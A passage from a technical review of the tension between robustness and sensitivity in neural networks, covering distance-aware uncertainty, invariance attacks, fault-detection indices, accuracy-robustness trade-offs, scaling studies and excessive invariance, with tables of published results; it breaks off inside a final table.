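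*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) calls a network distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on the input's distance from the boundary between classes, so the classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

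Their method replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as features move away from those seen in training. It also limits the spectral norms of the earlier layers to prevent collapse. This upper limit can also produce a lower one because the network consists of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most α < 1, it can shrink or grow the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction α, so each block has a gain between 1 − α and 1 + α.

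This guarantee weakens as blocks are added. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and L₂ is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A much smaller α tightens the bounds but forces each block to return its input almost unchanged, which limits what the network can learn. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a looser limit that preserves distances only approximately.

They tested the two changes separately and together. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In two of the tests, the networks were trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photo collections, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. In the third, the unfamiliar inputs were requests to a chatbot that fell outside the 150 services it offered.

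| Network | House numbers, after CIFAR-10 | House numbers, after CIFAR-100 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| Limited spectral norms only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 |
| New output layer only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 |
| Both changes | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 |

For images, most of the gain came from the new output layer. Limiting spectral norms as well lowered one score slightly and raised the other by less than the variation between training runs. For chatbot requests, both changes helped, and the combination slightly outperformed a group of ten ordinary networks, which scored 0.964.

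Later tests also cast doubt on the link between the two-sided condition and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found that enforcing the condition reduced collapse in small artificial examples, mostly because of the residual blocks. It improved detection on simple image collections, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue. It also made networks worse at classifying familiar objects under changed conditions. For example, a network trained on plain digits and tested on coloured ones performed worse when forced to keep colour in its features, because colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows.

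*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) compared an ordinary network trained with and without limited spectral norms. On six sets of unfamiliar images, the detection score differed between the two by at most 0.41 percentage points. The limit was 3, but the proof for residual blocks requires a value below 1, so neither network had a guaranteed lower bound.

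The same doubt applies to the original method. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the method limited only the convolution layers. Networks of this type also contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values, and some of these had Lipschitz constants of about 12 after training. The experiments therefore show that limiting spectral norms does little for images, but not what a network with a proven and useful L₁ would do.

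*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) still lists the condition as an assumption that follows from spectral normalisation. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) makes the more careful claim that normalising the output layers enforces only the upper bound.

Engineers can also test for collapse directly. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes leaving part of the available data out of training, then checking that the network doesn't map the held-out data onto familiar features. The paper's main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. An expert has to choose which data to leave out, such as all images taken at dusk, and the result applies only to the kind of novelty the expert chose.

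### The distance to a different correct answer

Collapse concerns features, but users are affected only when the final answer is wrong. A more direct measure starts from the correct answers. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct class of an input x to another class, excluding perturbations that make an image unrecognisable.

An invariance attack looks for a perturbation that changes the correct answer but not the network's prediction. It starts from an input that the network classifies correctly, and it succeeds at size ε if three conditions hold:

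- the perturbation is no larger than ε
- the correct class has changed to another class
- the network still predicts the old class.

Without the size limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with any 8 that the network mistakes for a 3, which would be an ordinary error. Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier used a definition with no size limit, but it required the perturbation to leave the output of an intermediate layer unchanged, which makes it close to a test for feature collapse.

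A network is too robust at an input if its certified radius there exceeds ε*. For a healthy CT slice, ε* is at most 1,300 HU, the size of the faint nodule. The nodule detector with halved gain has a certified radius of 2,700 HU, so an invariance attack on it is bound to succeed. A constant function is too robust at every input because its certified radius is infinite.

A radius below ε* is necessary but not sufficient, because the answer may still fail to change at the right point beyond the radius. Only a test on the changed input can show whether it does.

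Finding ε* is difficult because it depends on what people would answer. For handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues used a program that takes an image, such as an 8, slightly shifts and rotates images of other digits, and picks the closest match, such as a 3. It then groups the differing pixels into clusters and changes only some of those clusters in the 8, looking for the smallest change that still produces a 3. People label the results, and an attempt counts as successful if more than 70% of them choose the same new digit.

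Each successful change gives an upper limit on ε*, since a smaller one might also have worked. The labels don't depend on any network, so testers can compare many networks on the same images by how often each gives the new answer. Several networks with high robust accuracy often kept the old answer.

The search took minutes per image, and people who edited digits by hand did better than the program at the larger of the two sizes they tried. The search also compares images pixel by pixel, which works for centred digits but not for most photographs. For CT scans, radiologists would have to judge edited images, and would probably disagree about the faintest nodules. This measure therefore requires experts to supply not only a distance but also the correct answer for inputs close to the boundary, where it is hardest to give.

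### Directional tests and monotonicity

A directional test changes an input in a stated way and checks whether the output moves in the expected direction. That direction is often easier to know than the exact value the output should have. Adding a positive phrase to a text, the example from the draft standard by ISO/IEC (2025), is such a test. It comes from CheckList, a method that applies automatic changes to many sentences. The result is the share of cases that fail, and the draft requires testers to set the acceptable share in advance. Testers only compare the outputs before and after the change, so they don't need to know the correct answer for each text.

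The pass rule in the ISO/IEC example allows a small fall in confidence, so a constant function always passes. A directional test has to require a minimum rise in confidence to count as evidence of sensitivity.

Monotonicity extends the idea from a sample of cases to the whole operating domain. A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never moves the output the wrong way. For example, a driverless car's braking command should never weaken because the gap to the car ahead has shrunk. A constant braking command is also monotone, so here too a minimum response is needed. For an output that should rise with input i, the requirement is

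f(x with input i raised by t) − f(x) ≥ m × t,

for every x in the domain and every increase t that stays inside it. The number m is an inverse Lipschitz bound for one direction, with a sign attached.

This avoids the main weakness of the two-sided condition because it doesn't constrain the response to noise in other directions. Suppose a radiologist wants a faint nodule of 1,300 HU to raise the nodule detector's score by at least 0.3. The gain along the nodule's pattern must then be at least 0.3/1,300, or 0.00023 per HU. The original detector meets this requirement with a gain of 0.0003 per HU, but the version with half that gain does not.

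Directional tests also complement the Lipschitz star by checking whether an output moves in the right direction when an input changes. The star's arms show only how strongly the output can respond to each input. A flight-time network with a long arm for distance could, in principle, predict shorter flights for longer routes.

An expert has to state the direction of the required response, its minimum size and the range of inputs over which both hold. The range matters because some relationships reverse. Fever and hypothermia are both dangerous, for example, so a rise in body temperature can increase or reduce risk. The expert also has to decide which inputs can sensibly change alone. In the flight-time network, lengthening the route without changing the initial estimate of the flight time would describe a flight that could hardly exist, so a realistic test would change both.

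### The fault-detection index

Control engineers have long measured robustness and sensitivity together in systems that detect faults in machines. A typical detector runs a mathematical model, called an observer, alongside the machine and subtracts the predicted measurements from the actual ones. The difference, called the residual, should stay small under disturbances, such as a change in load, and grow when a component fails.

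Intriago, Intriago and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Detection for Grid-Forming Inverters in Islanded Droop-Controlled AC Microgrids*, write the two requirements as

‖residual from disturbance w‖ ≤ α‖w‖ and ‖residual from fault f‖ ≥ β‖f‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a signal over a period of time. The smallest α that works is the H-infinity norm, the largest gain from disturbances. The largest β that works is the H-minus index, the smallest gain from faults. A good detector has a small α and a large β. Unlike the two-sided Lipschitz condition, this pair of numbers applies the upper and lower limits to different kinds of change.

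Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters, and the detector's residual is the first reading minus the second. A change in air pressure shifts the first reading by w and the second by 0.9w, which leaves 0.1w in the residual. A fault in the first altimeter shifts only that altimeter's reading, by f. The residual is therefore 0.1w + f, so α is 0.1, β is 1 and the ratio β/α is 10. Amplifying the residual would multiply both gains by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

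Intriago and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the largest residual that disturbances alone can cause. If pressure changes shift the first reading by at most 20 metres, the threshold is 2 metres. A fault of 3 metres may go unnoticed, because a pressure change in the opposite direction can reduce the residual to 1 metre. Only faults above 4 metres are certain to set off the alarm. In general, a fault is certain to be detected if it is larger than 2αW/β, where W is the largest disturbance.

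A second possible fault, a blockage, might shift the first reading by f and the second by 0.6f, leaving only 0.4f in the residual. If the faults occur one at a time, β falls to 0.4 and the guaranteed size rises to 10 metres. The index depends on the fault that is hardest to detect, so adding a fault to the list can lower it but never raise it. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) recommends also measuring how evenly a detector responds to different faults. If this measure is near 1, the detector's gain is almost the same for all of them, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

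Dong, Pan and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Multivariate Detection and Estimation with Fault Frequency Content Information* that many systems respond less and less as changes get faster. The H-minus index of these systems is therefore zero when calculated over all frequencies, so engineers calculate it only for the frequencies at which faults are likely, such as low frequencies for faults that develop slowly.

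Random noise needs a different measure from other disturbances. By the worst-case measure, the nodule detector would have a ratio of 1, because noise could take the exact shape of a nodule. Dong and colleagues avoid this by pairing the H-minus index with the H2 norm, which measures the typical size of the response to random noise. For the nodule detector, typical noise moves the score by 0.017 and a faint nodule moves it by 0.39, or 23 times as much. In their design method, the engineer also has to choose a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reduction in noise counts compared with a stronger response to faults.

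The index requires detailed knowledge of the system. Intriago and colleagues had to work out how each fault, such as a loss of efficiency in an inverter, enters the equations of a small power grid. Nobody can write such equations for a tumour or a pedestrian.

Neural networks can replace part of this knowledge with data, but so far with weaker guarantees. In *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees*, Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2025) trained one network per sensor on measurements from a healthy system with artificial faults added. Each network should respond to faults in its own sensor and ignore those in the others. The researchers proved a low upper limit on the gain from other sensors' faults, which guarantees robustness to them. For faults in a network's own sensor, they proved only a high upper limit, which allows a strong response but doesn't require one. A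 constant function would satisfy both limits. They describe the high limit as a necessary condition and leave a sufficient one to future work.

The actual response therefore came from training. In 1,000 simulated tests of a vehicle's suspension, with faults that peaked at no more than 0.1, the first network estimated faults in the first sensor with an average error of 0.0080. The second network, which should have returned zero in those tests, had the same average error. The averages are small, but they are little help in determining the smallest fault the networks would reliably detect.

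A different neural-network observer, in *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023), shows why a lower limit is needed. Abrupt sensor faults produced large residuals. When a fault appeared smoothly, the observer detected it but couldn't identify the faulty sensor. The residual then shrank while the fault was still present, because the observer was stable enough to follow the faulty readings.

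## Can a network be both robust and sensitive?

The hypothetical nodule detector ignores scanner noise and still responds to nodules because the two change a scan in almost entirely different directions. When noise and a meaningful change move the input in the same direction, arithmetic limits how well any function can ignore the noise and still respond to the change.

Suppose a network controls a car's brakes using one input, the measured distance to an obstacle. The braking command must rise from 0 to 1 as the obstacle comes 2 metres closer, and sensor noise can shift a reading by up to 0.5 metres. If we divide the 2 metres into four steps of 0.5 metres, the command must rise by at least 0.25 in one of them, because it rises by 1 in total. Noise can shift a reading from one end of that step to the other, so no network that meets this braking requirement can keep the effect of noise below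 0.25 everywhere.

In general, let η be the largest shift that noise can cause in the input, Δ the size of the meaningful change in the input, and ρ the required change in the output. If n is Δ/η rounded up, then n steps no longer than η cover the whole change, and at least one of them changes the output by ρ/n or more, so the tolerance cannot be below ρ/n. With a better sensor, for which η is 0.2 metres, there are ten steps and the tolerance must be at least 0.1. It can be exactly 0.1 only if the command rises by the same amount in every step.

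The argument applies to any function, including a discontinuous one, regardless of the amount of training data. It requires only that the readings in between can occur in use.

### Ways around the limit

Only noise in the direction of the meaningful change counts. Along the nodule's pattern, two scans of the same patient typically differ by 56 HU, so a faint nodule of 1,300 HU takes 24 steps of that size. If the nodule has to raise the score by 0.39, at least one of those steps must raise it by 0.016 or more. The detector's actual figure for noise of this size is 0.017, which is close to the best possible. A second sensor can help in the same way. An approaching obstacle shifts both the camera and radar readings, but the sensors' errors seldom do if they are independent.

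Better measurements reduce η itself. Averaging seven readings with independent errors reduces a typical error of 0.5 metres to about 0.19 metres. The extra readings take time, though, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all seven share.

A classifier can also abstain. Brau and colleagues describe a design that adds an "abstain" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus L√2 × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε the required radius. The network gives an ordinary answer only if the top score is higher than this, which means the certified radius is larger than ε. Two inputs that receive different ordinary answers are then more than 2ε apart, so noise of size 2ε or less cannot turn "nodule" into "no nodule". It can still turn either answer into an abstention. A radiologist can then look at the scan again, but a car approaching an obstacle still has to act.

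Adding a threshold does not remove the limit. Suppose the car brakes fully whenever the command is above 0.5 and does not brake otherwise. Noise now has no effect at most distances, but close to the threshold even the smallest shift changes the braking by 1 instead of 0.25. The calcium grades described earlier had the same problem. Brau and colleagues note that the predicted class always changes abruptly at the boundary, so no classifier that returns different classes for different inputs has a finite Lipschitz constant. (When they call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its scores are Lipschitz.)

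An abrupt boundary does no harm if real inputs never come near it. Whether a classifier can be both robust and sensitive therefore depends on how far apart the classes are.

### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. The first input equals the class in, say, 95% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each of the other inputs is a weak clue, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ for class +1 or −μ for class −1, where μ is small.

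With 10,000 weak clues and μ = 0.03, a single clue is almost useless. But the average of the clues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses only the average is right in more than 99% of cases. A perturbation that shifts every clue by 0.06 towards the other class reverses the sign of the average, and robust accuracy falls below 1%. The same perturbation barely affects the first input, which is either 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that input is right in 95% of cases with or without the perturbation.

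Combining the two kinds of input doesn't remove the conflict. A classifier that is right in 99 cases out of 100 makes only one error. The first input points to the wrong class in five of the 100 cases, so the classifier must follow the weak clues over the first input in at least four of those five. The perturbation makes the other 95 cases look exactly like these five, with the first input pointing to one class and the weak clues to the other. The classifier again follows the weak clues in at least four-fifths of them, but the weak clues are now wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

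If p is the share of cases in which the first input is right, a classifier with an error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most

e × p/(1 − p).

The limit is 76% at 96% accuracy and rises to 95% at 95% accuracy. Using the first input alone is enough to reach 95% on both. Unlimited training data wouldn't change these limits, because they follow from the task itself.

The step argument explains why the task is so difficult. On the weak clues alone, a shift of 0.06 turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. One perturbation therefore covers the whole difference between the classes, so a robust classifier would have to ignore the change it uses to tell them apart.

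Training determines which of the two kinds of input the classifier relies on. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear method, trained normally on this task, reaches over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same method on worst-case perturbations gives 95% for both. On real images, they found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) made a trade-off of this kind the guiding principle for designing defences in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

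### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image collections do not overlap in this way. In four collections, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, measured as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

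| Collection | Usual test perturbation | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 house numbers.

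Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever every two classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from all others. After a perturbation smaller than r, the picture is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays correct. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual test perturbation.

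Tsipras and colleagues' task fails this condition because its bell curves extend indefinitely, so examples of the two classes can be arbitrarily close. Their limit also applies only to perturbations large enough to reverse the weak clues, while the usual test perturbations are small compared with the gaps in the table.

The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to find it. Building it would require every image that could belong to each class, and a dataset contains only a sample. A cat photograph and a dog photograph from outside CIFAR-10 could be closer together than any such pair in it.

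Yang and colleagues therefore blame the training methods for the trade-off seen in practice. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network was 93.8% accurate, but an attack reduced this to zero. A network with adversarial training was 83.5% accurate, and 43.5% accurate under attack. On its own training images, however, it was still about 93% accurate under attack, so its robustness on those images did not carry over to new ones.

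Dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap. Adding it to one robust training method raised accuracy on the house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Some of the trade-off remained, since an ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% accuracy on the same images.

Many safety-critical tasks have no gap between their classes. In the Japanese screening study, nodules of 3.9 mm and 4.1 mm fall on opposite sides of the 4 mm limit, although their scans are nearly identical. No classifier can be robust on both sides of such a limit. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that carefully selected image collections may give a false sense of security.

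### Any boundary with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A classifier with a low Lipschitz constant can still draw complex, irregular boundaries between classes, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) show in *Pay attention to your loss*. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 100, dividing all its scores by 100 lowers the constant to 1. The highest score is still the highest, so every prediction stays the same. The network's actual robustness also stays the same, because its margins shrink by the same factor.

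For two classes, they also prove that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can reproduce any boundary. The function returns the input's distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input can't change this value by more than the distance moved, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius equals the distance at which the answer changes, so no certificate for the same boundary could be larger. In their experiments, networks limited to a constant of 1 reproduced the jagged outline of a fractal snowflake and learned random labels for the CIFAR-100 photographs with 99.96% accuracy.

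The position of the boundary still limits robustness. For example, if the scans of 90 healthy patients all lie at 0 on a line and those of 10 ill patients all lie at 1, a boundary at 0.5 classifies everyone correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. If a tester requires a radius of 0.8, the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. Moving the boundary to 1.5 raises robust accuracy to 90%, but the classifier then misses every ill patient.

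Béthune and colleagues prove a similar result for the average certified radius, where a radius counts as negative if the answer is wrong. The classifier with the highest average can be wrong almost half the time, even when the two classes do not overlap. This is possible because wrong answers close to the boundary lower the average only slightly, so right answers far from the boundary can outweigh them.

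### Regression and control

Dividing by 100 doesn't work for a network that returns a number, because the size of the number matters. The braking command had to rise by 1 over 2 metres, which requires a gain of at least 0.5 per metre. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 0.3 per metre can raise it by no more than 0.6. The errors at the two ends must therefore add up to at least 0.4, so at least one of the two commands is wrong by 0.2 or more. In general, if the output must change by ρ over an input distance Δ, a network with Lipschitz constant K has an error of at least (ρ − KΔ)/2 at one end or both.

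*Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) extends this from two inputs to a whole task. It looks for the smallest Lipschitz constant a function can have while keeping its average loss within a fixed amount of the lowest achievable under a given Lipschitz limit. The answer depends only on the data and on how the loss is calculated, so it applies to networks of any design. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but in any useful task its loss is too high. The function with the smallest Lipschitz constant that meets the loss requirement therefore uses all the extra loss allowed, and lowering the constant further requires allowing more.

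However, a classifier's loss can rise without its accuracy falling. In one of their examples, a classifier had to tell the black squares of a chessboard pattern from the white ones. As they allowed more loss, the Lipschitz constant fell and the classifier became steadily less confident, but its accuracy stayed at 93% until the extra loss reached 0.25, when it dropped to 54%. This agrees with the result of Béthune and colleagues, since a classifier can lose a lot of confidence before it gives a different answer. A network that outputs a steering angle or a braking force has no such confidence to lose before its answer changes.

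In control, the best gain also depends on how much noise the designer expects. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane has a variance of 1, and a camera measures it with a noise variance of 0.25. A network estimates the distance by multiplying the reading by a gain K. The average squared error is (1 − K)² + K² × (noise variance).

| Gain | Error with expected noise (0.25) | Error with four times the noise (1) |
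|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

A gain of 0.8 is the most accurate for the expected noise, but it does worse than 0.5 if rain or darkness quadruples the noise variance. Krishnan and colleagues cite *Accuracy prevents robustness in perception-based control*, a 2020 conference paper by Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, as part of the earlier evidence for a fundamental trade-off.

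### Why a single radius is not enough

All these results depend on the choice of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Their lemma, described earlier, is that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two inputs as 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

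If the distance is not aligned, a single radius can't prevent both kinds of fault. Some input x then has a neighbour of another class at distance ε* and an input of its own class further away. A network that is robust only up to ε* may still misclassify the more distant input, but extending its robustness beyond ε* guarantees that it misclassifies the neighbour.

In the CT example, a Euclidean radius large enough to cover scanner noise would also cover the faint nodule.

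Robustness and sensitivity are compatible under the lemma, since a perfect classifier would have both. The nodule detector handles ordinary noise and faint nodules well, even though its certified radius is only 1,000 HU. However, the lemma means that an engineer cannot pick a simple distance, train for robustness within it, and expect the result to match what matters to a radiologist.

### How much more data would help

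A robust and accurate classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this with an artificial task in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Every input except the last is randomly +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination. The last input reveals the class directly, but its value is tiny, for example +0.01 or −0.01.

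A classifier can be accurate by using only the sign of the last input. A perturbation of 0.01 can erase that sign, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, the combinations in the training data give no information about combinations outside it.

For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses 23 inputs, of which 22 are random signs with about 4.2 million combinations. The training data covers at most 1.2% of these, and any classifier trained on it can do no better than chance on the rest. Its robust accuracy, on average over all possible rules, stays below 51%, even though a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

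Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10, whose real images follow no arbitrary rule. They split the images into 3,072 independent patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along each, and trained networks on selected patterns.

| Patterns kept | Share of all variation | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
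| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the faint patterns carry a lot of information about the class, but small perturbations can overwrite them. When the researchers kept the first 16 patterns and everything after the first 512, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, while a robust one reached a robust accuracy of only 35%. Part of the accuracy lost in robust training therefore comes from details so faint that a person would hardly notice their absence. Losing them may not matter in a photograph of a horse, but a faint detail in a medical scan may be the first sign of disease.

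Prach and Lampert kept the amount of computing constant and found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.141 by about 5 percentage points. More computing with the same data also helped, but much less, and the benefit levelled off.

They also ruled out two other explanations. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fit the training images almost perfectly, with certified radii as large as 1, so the networks were not too small or too restricted. A single design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the loss used to train it. If each doubling of the data added 5 points, raising 61.7% to 90% would take nearly six doublings, or about 50 times as much data. The actual amount is probably higher, because gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

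### More computing and the plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, avoided the shortage of photographs by generating artificial ones. They applied adversarial training to networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, using 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. To the results they fitted the formula

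loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A, B, a, b and E are constants, which partly depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last one, E, remains however large they become.

They used the formula to choose the best size for a given budget, and trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% for changes of up to 8/255 (0.031) per value, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. This figure is an upper bound because it was measured with a set of four attacks, AutoAttack, which the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses. The network's ordinary accuracy was 93.68%. The record has hardly changed since, and in October 2026 Brau and colleagues gave 74% as the best result.

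With unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The best network had used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve by almost nine powers of ten. It also applies only to the training methods of the time, and a better method could follow a different curve.

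To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team classified these images and were right about 64% of the time on average, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the same images before the attack. If they would have been right on all the remaining images, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

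The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four people had recognised the original class with enough confidence. Some of these images no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the 727, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. A network that kept its original answer for such an image would be too robust. The closest pair of differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart, yet changes of 0.031 were enough to alter what people saw. The gaps measured by Yang and colleagues therefore overstate how far an image is from a different correct answer.

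The best network falls 26 percentage points short of a perfect score. About 7 of those points come from invalid images and 19 from images that people could still recognise. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score about 96.5%, so most of the remaining gap is due to the network rather than the test.

The close match between the predicted plateau and the human score is less convincing than it looks. The human score comes from only three people, all from the research team, and the attacks they faced were designed to fool the network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower their score. The plateau, by contrast, is the predicted score for a hypothetical network with unlimited training, facing attacks aimed directly at it.

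Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the failures on recognisable images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. Repeating this many times gave a sample of the images the network confidently classifies as cats. They measured how many independent directions the sample varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20.

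A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. If a network classifies everything in such a set as a cat, then any picture of a dog is close to an image the network classifies as a cat. The average squared distance between two random images with values between 0 and 1 is 1/6 per value, or 512 over all 3,072 values. If a set covers most directions, only the remaining directions add much to an image's distance from it. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set extends in more directions.

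Among 18 networks, those with fewer directions had higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts. Even the most robust networks still had far more directions than real photographs do. The generated images began to resemble the object only in the few classes where the number of directions came closest to that of real photographs.

The comparison across networks doesn't show whether having fewer directions makes a network robust or the reverse, since training a network to be robust could itself reduce the number of directions. The comparison with photographs is also somewhat biased against the networks, because people would recognise a cat in a noisy or distorted picture too, and a collection of clean photographs leaves such pictures out.

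## What goes wrong when a network is made too robust?

A network that is too robust gives the same answer to inputs that need different answers. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. The usual robustness tests can't detect it, because they count an unchanged answer as a success.

### Different images with identical scores

Jacobsen and colleagues found excessive invariance even in networks not trained to be robust. They built a classifier whose layers can all run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it in reverse recovers the image exactly. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest have no effect on the predicted class.

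The researchers combined the scores from photograph A with the ignored numbers from photograph B, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as A. The network was about as accurate as two standard ones, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. An approximate version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, a standard network that can't run backwards.

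Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For each example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If one feature is enough to bring p close to 1, the loss is already close to 0, and using other features that also reveal the class would barely reduce it. Those features can end up among the ignored numbers. In the digit experiments, a separate classifier given only the ignored numbers was more accurate than the original.

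A reversible network loses none of the information that an image contains about its class. That information therefore splits into two parts:

I(image) = I(ignored numbers) + I(scores | ignored numbers),

where the last term is what the scores add for someone who already has the ignored numbers. The researchers proposed a loss that pushes I(ignored numbers) towards zero, so that the scores have to carry everything. It trains a separate classifier to read the class from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail.

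To test this, they marked each training digit with a single pixel whose position revealed the class, and left the pixel out of the test images. With cross-entropy, the reversible network made no errors in training but got 57.1% of the test images wrong, because it had learned to rely on the pixel instead of the digit's shape. The new loss reduced this to 34.7%. When a background texture revealed the class instead, the new loss reduced errors only from 73.7% to 60.0%.

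### Small edits that change a digit

Training for robustness can add to the problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at half brightness. This removes most small changes in brightness, which makes the classifier very robust. It also removes strokes just below the cut-off, so images of a one and a four can become identical.

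Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect with invariance attacks on MNIST digits. Their program edited 100 test digits in each of two ways. The first changed only a few pixels, about 26 of the 784 on average in successful edits. The second blended each digit towards a similar-looking digit of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

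Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unedited. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the study's 100 unedited digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of the images with few changed pixels, 21 of the blends of up to 0.3, and 37 of the blends of up to 0.4. Editing by hand at 0.4 changed what people saw in 88% of cases.

The researchers then tested an ordinary network and five robust ones on the successful edits. Two of the robust networks, ABS and Binary-ABS, compare an image with a learned model of each digit. The table shows how often each network's answer matched the new answer people gave.

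| Network | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
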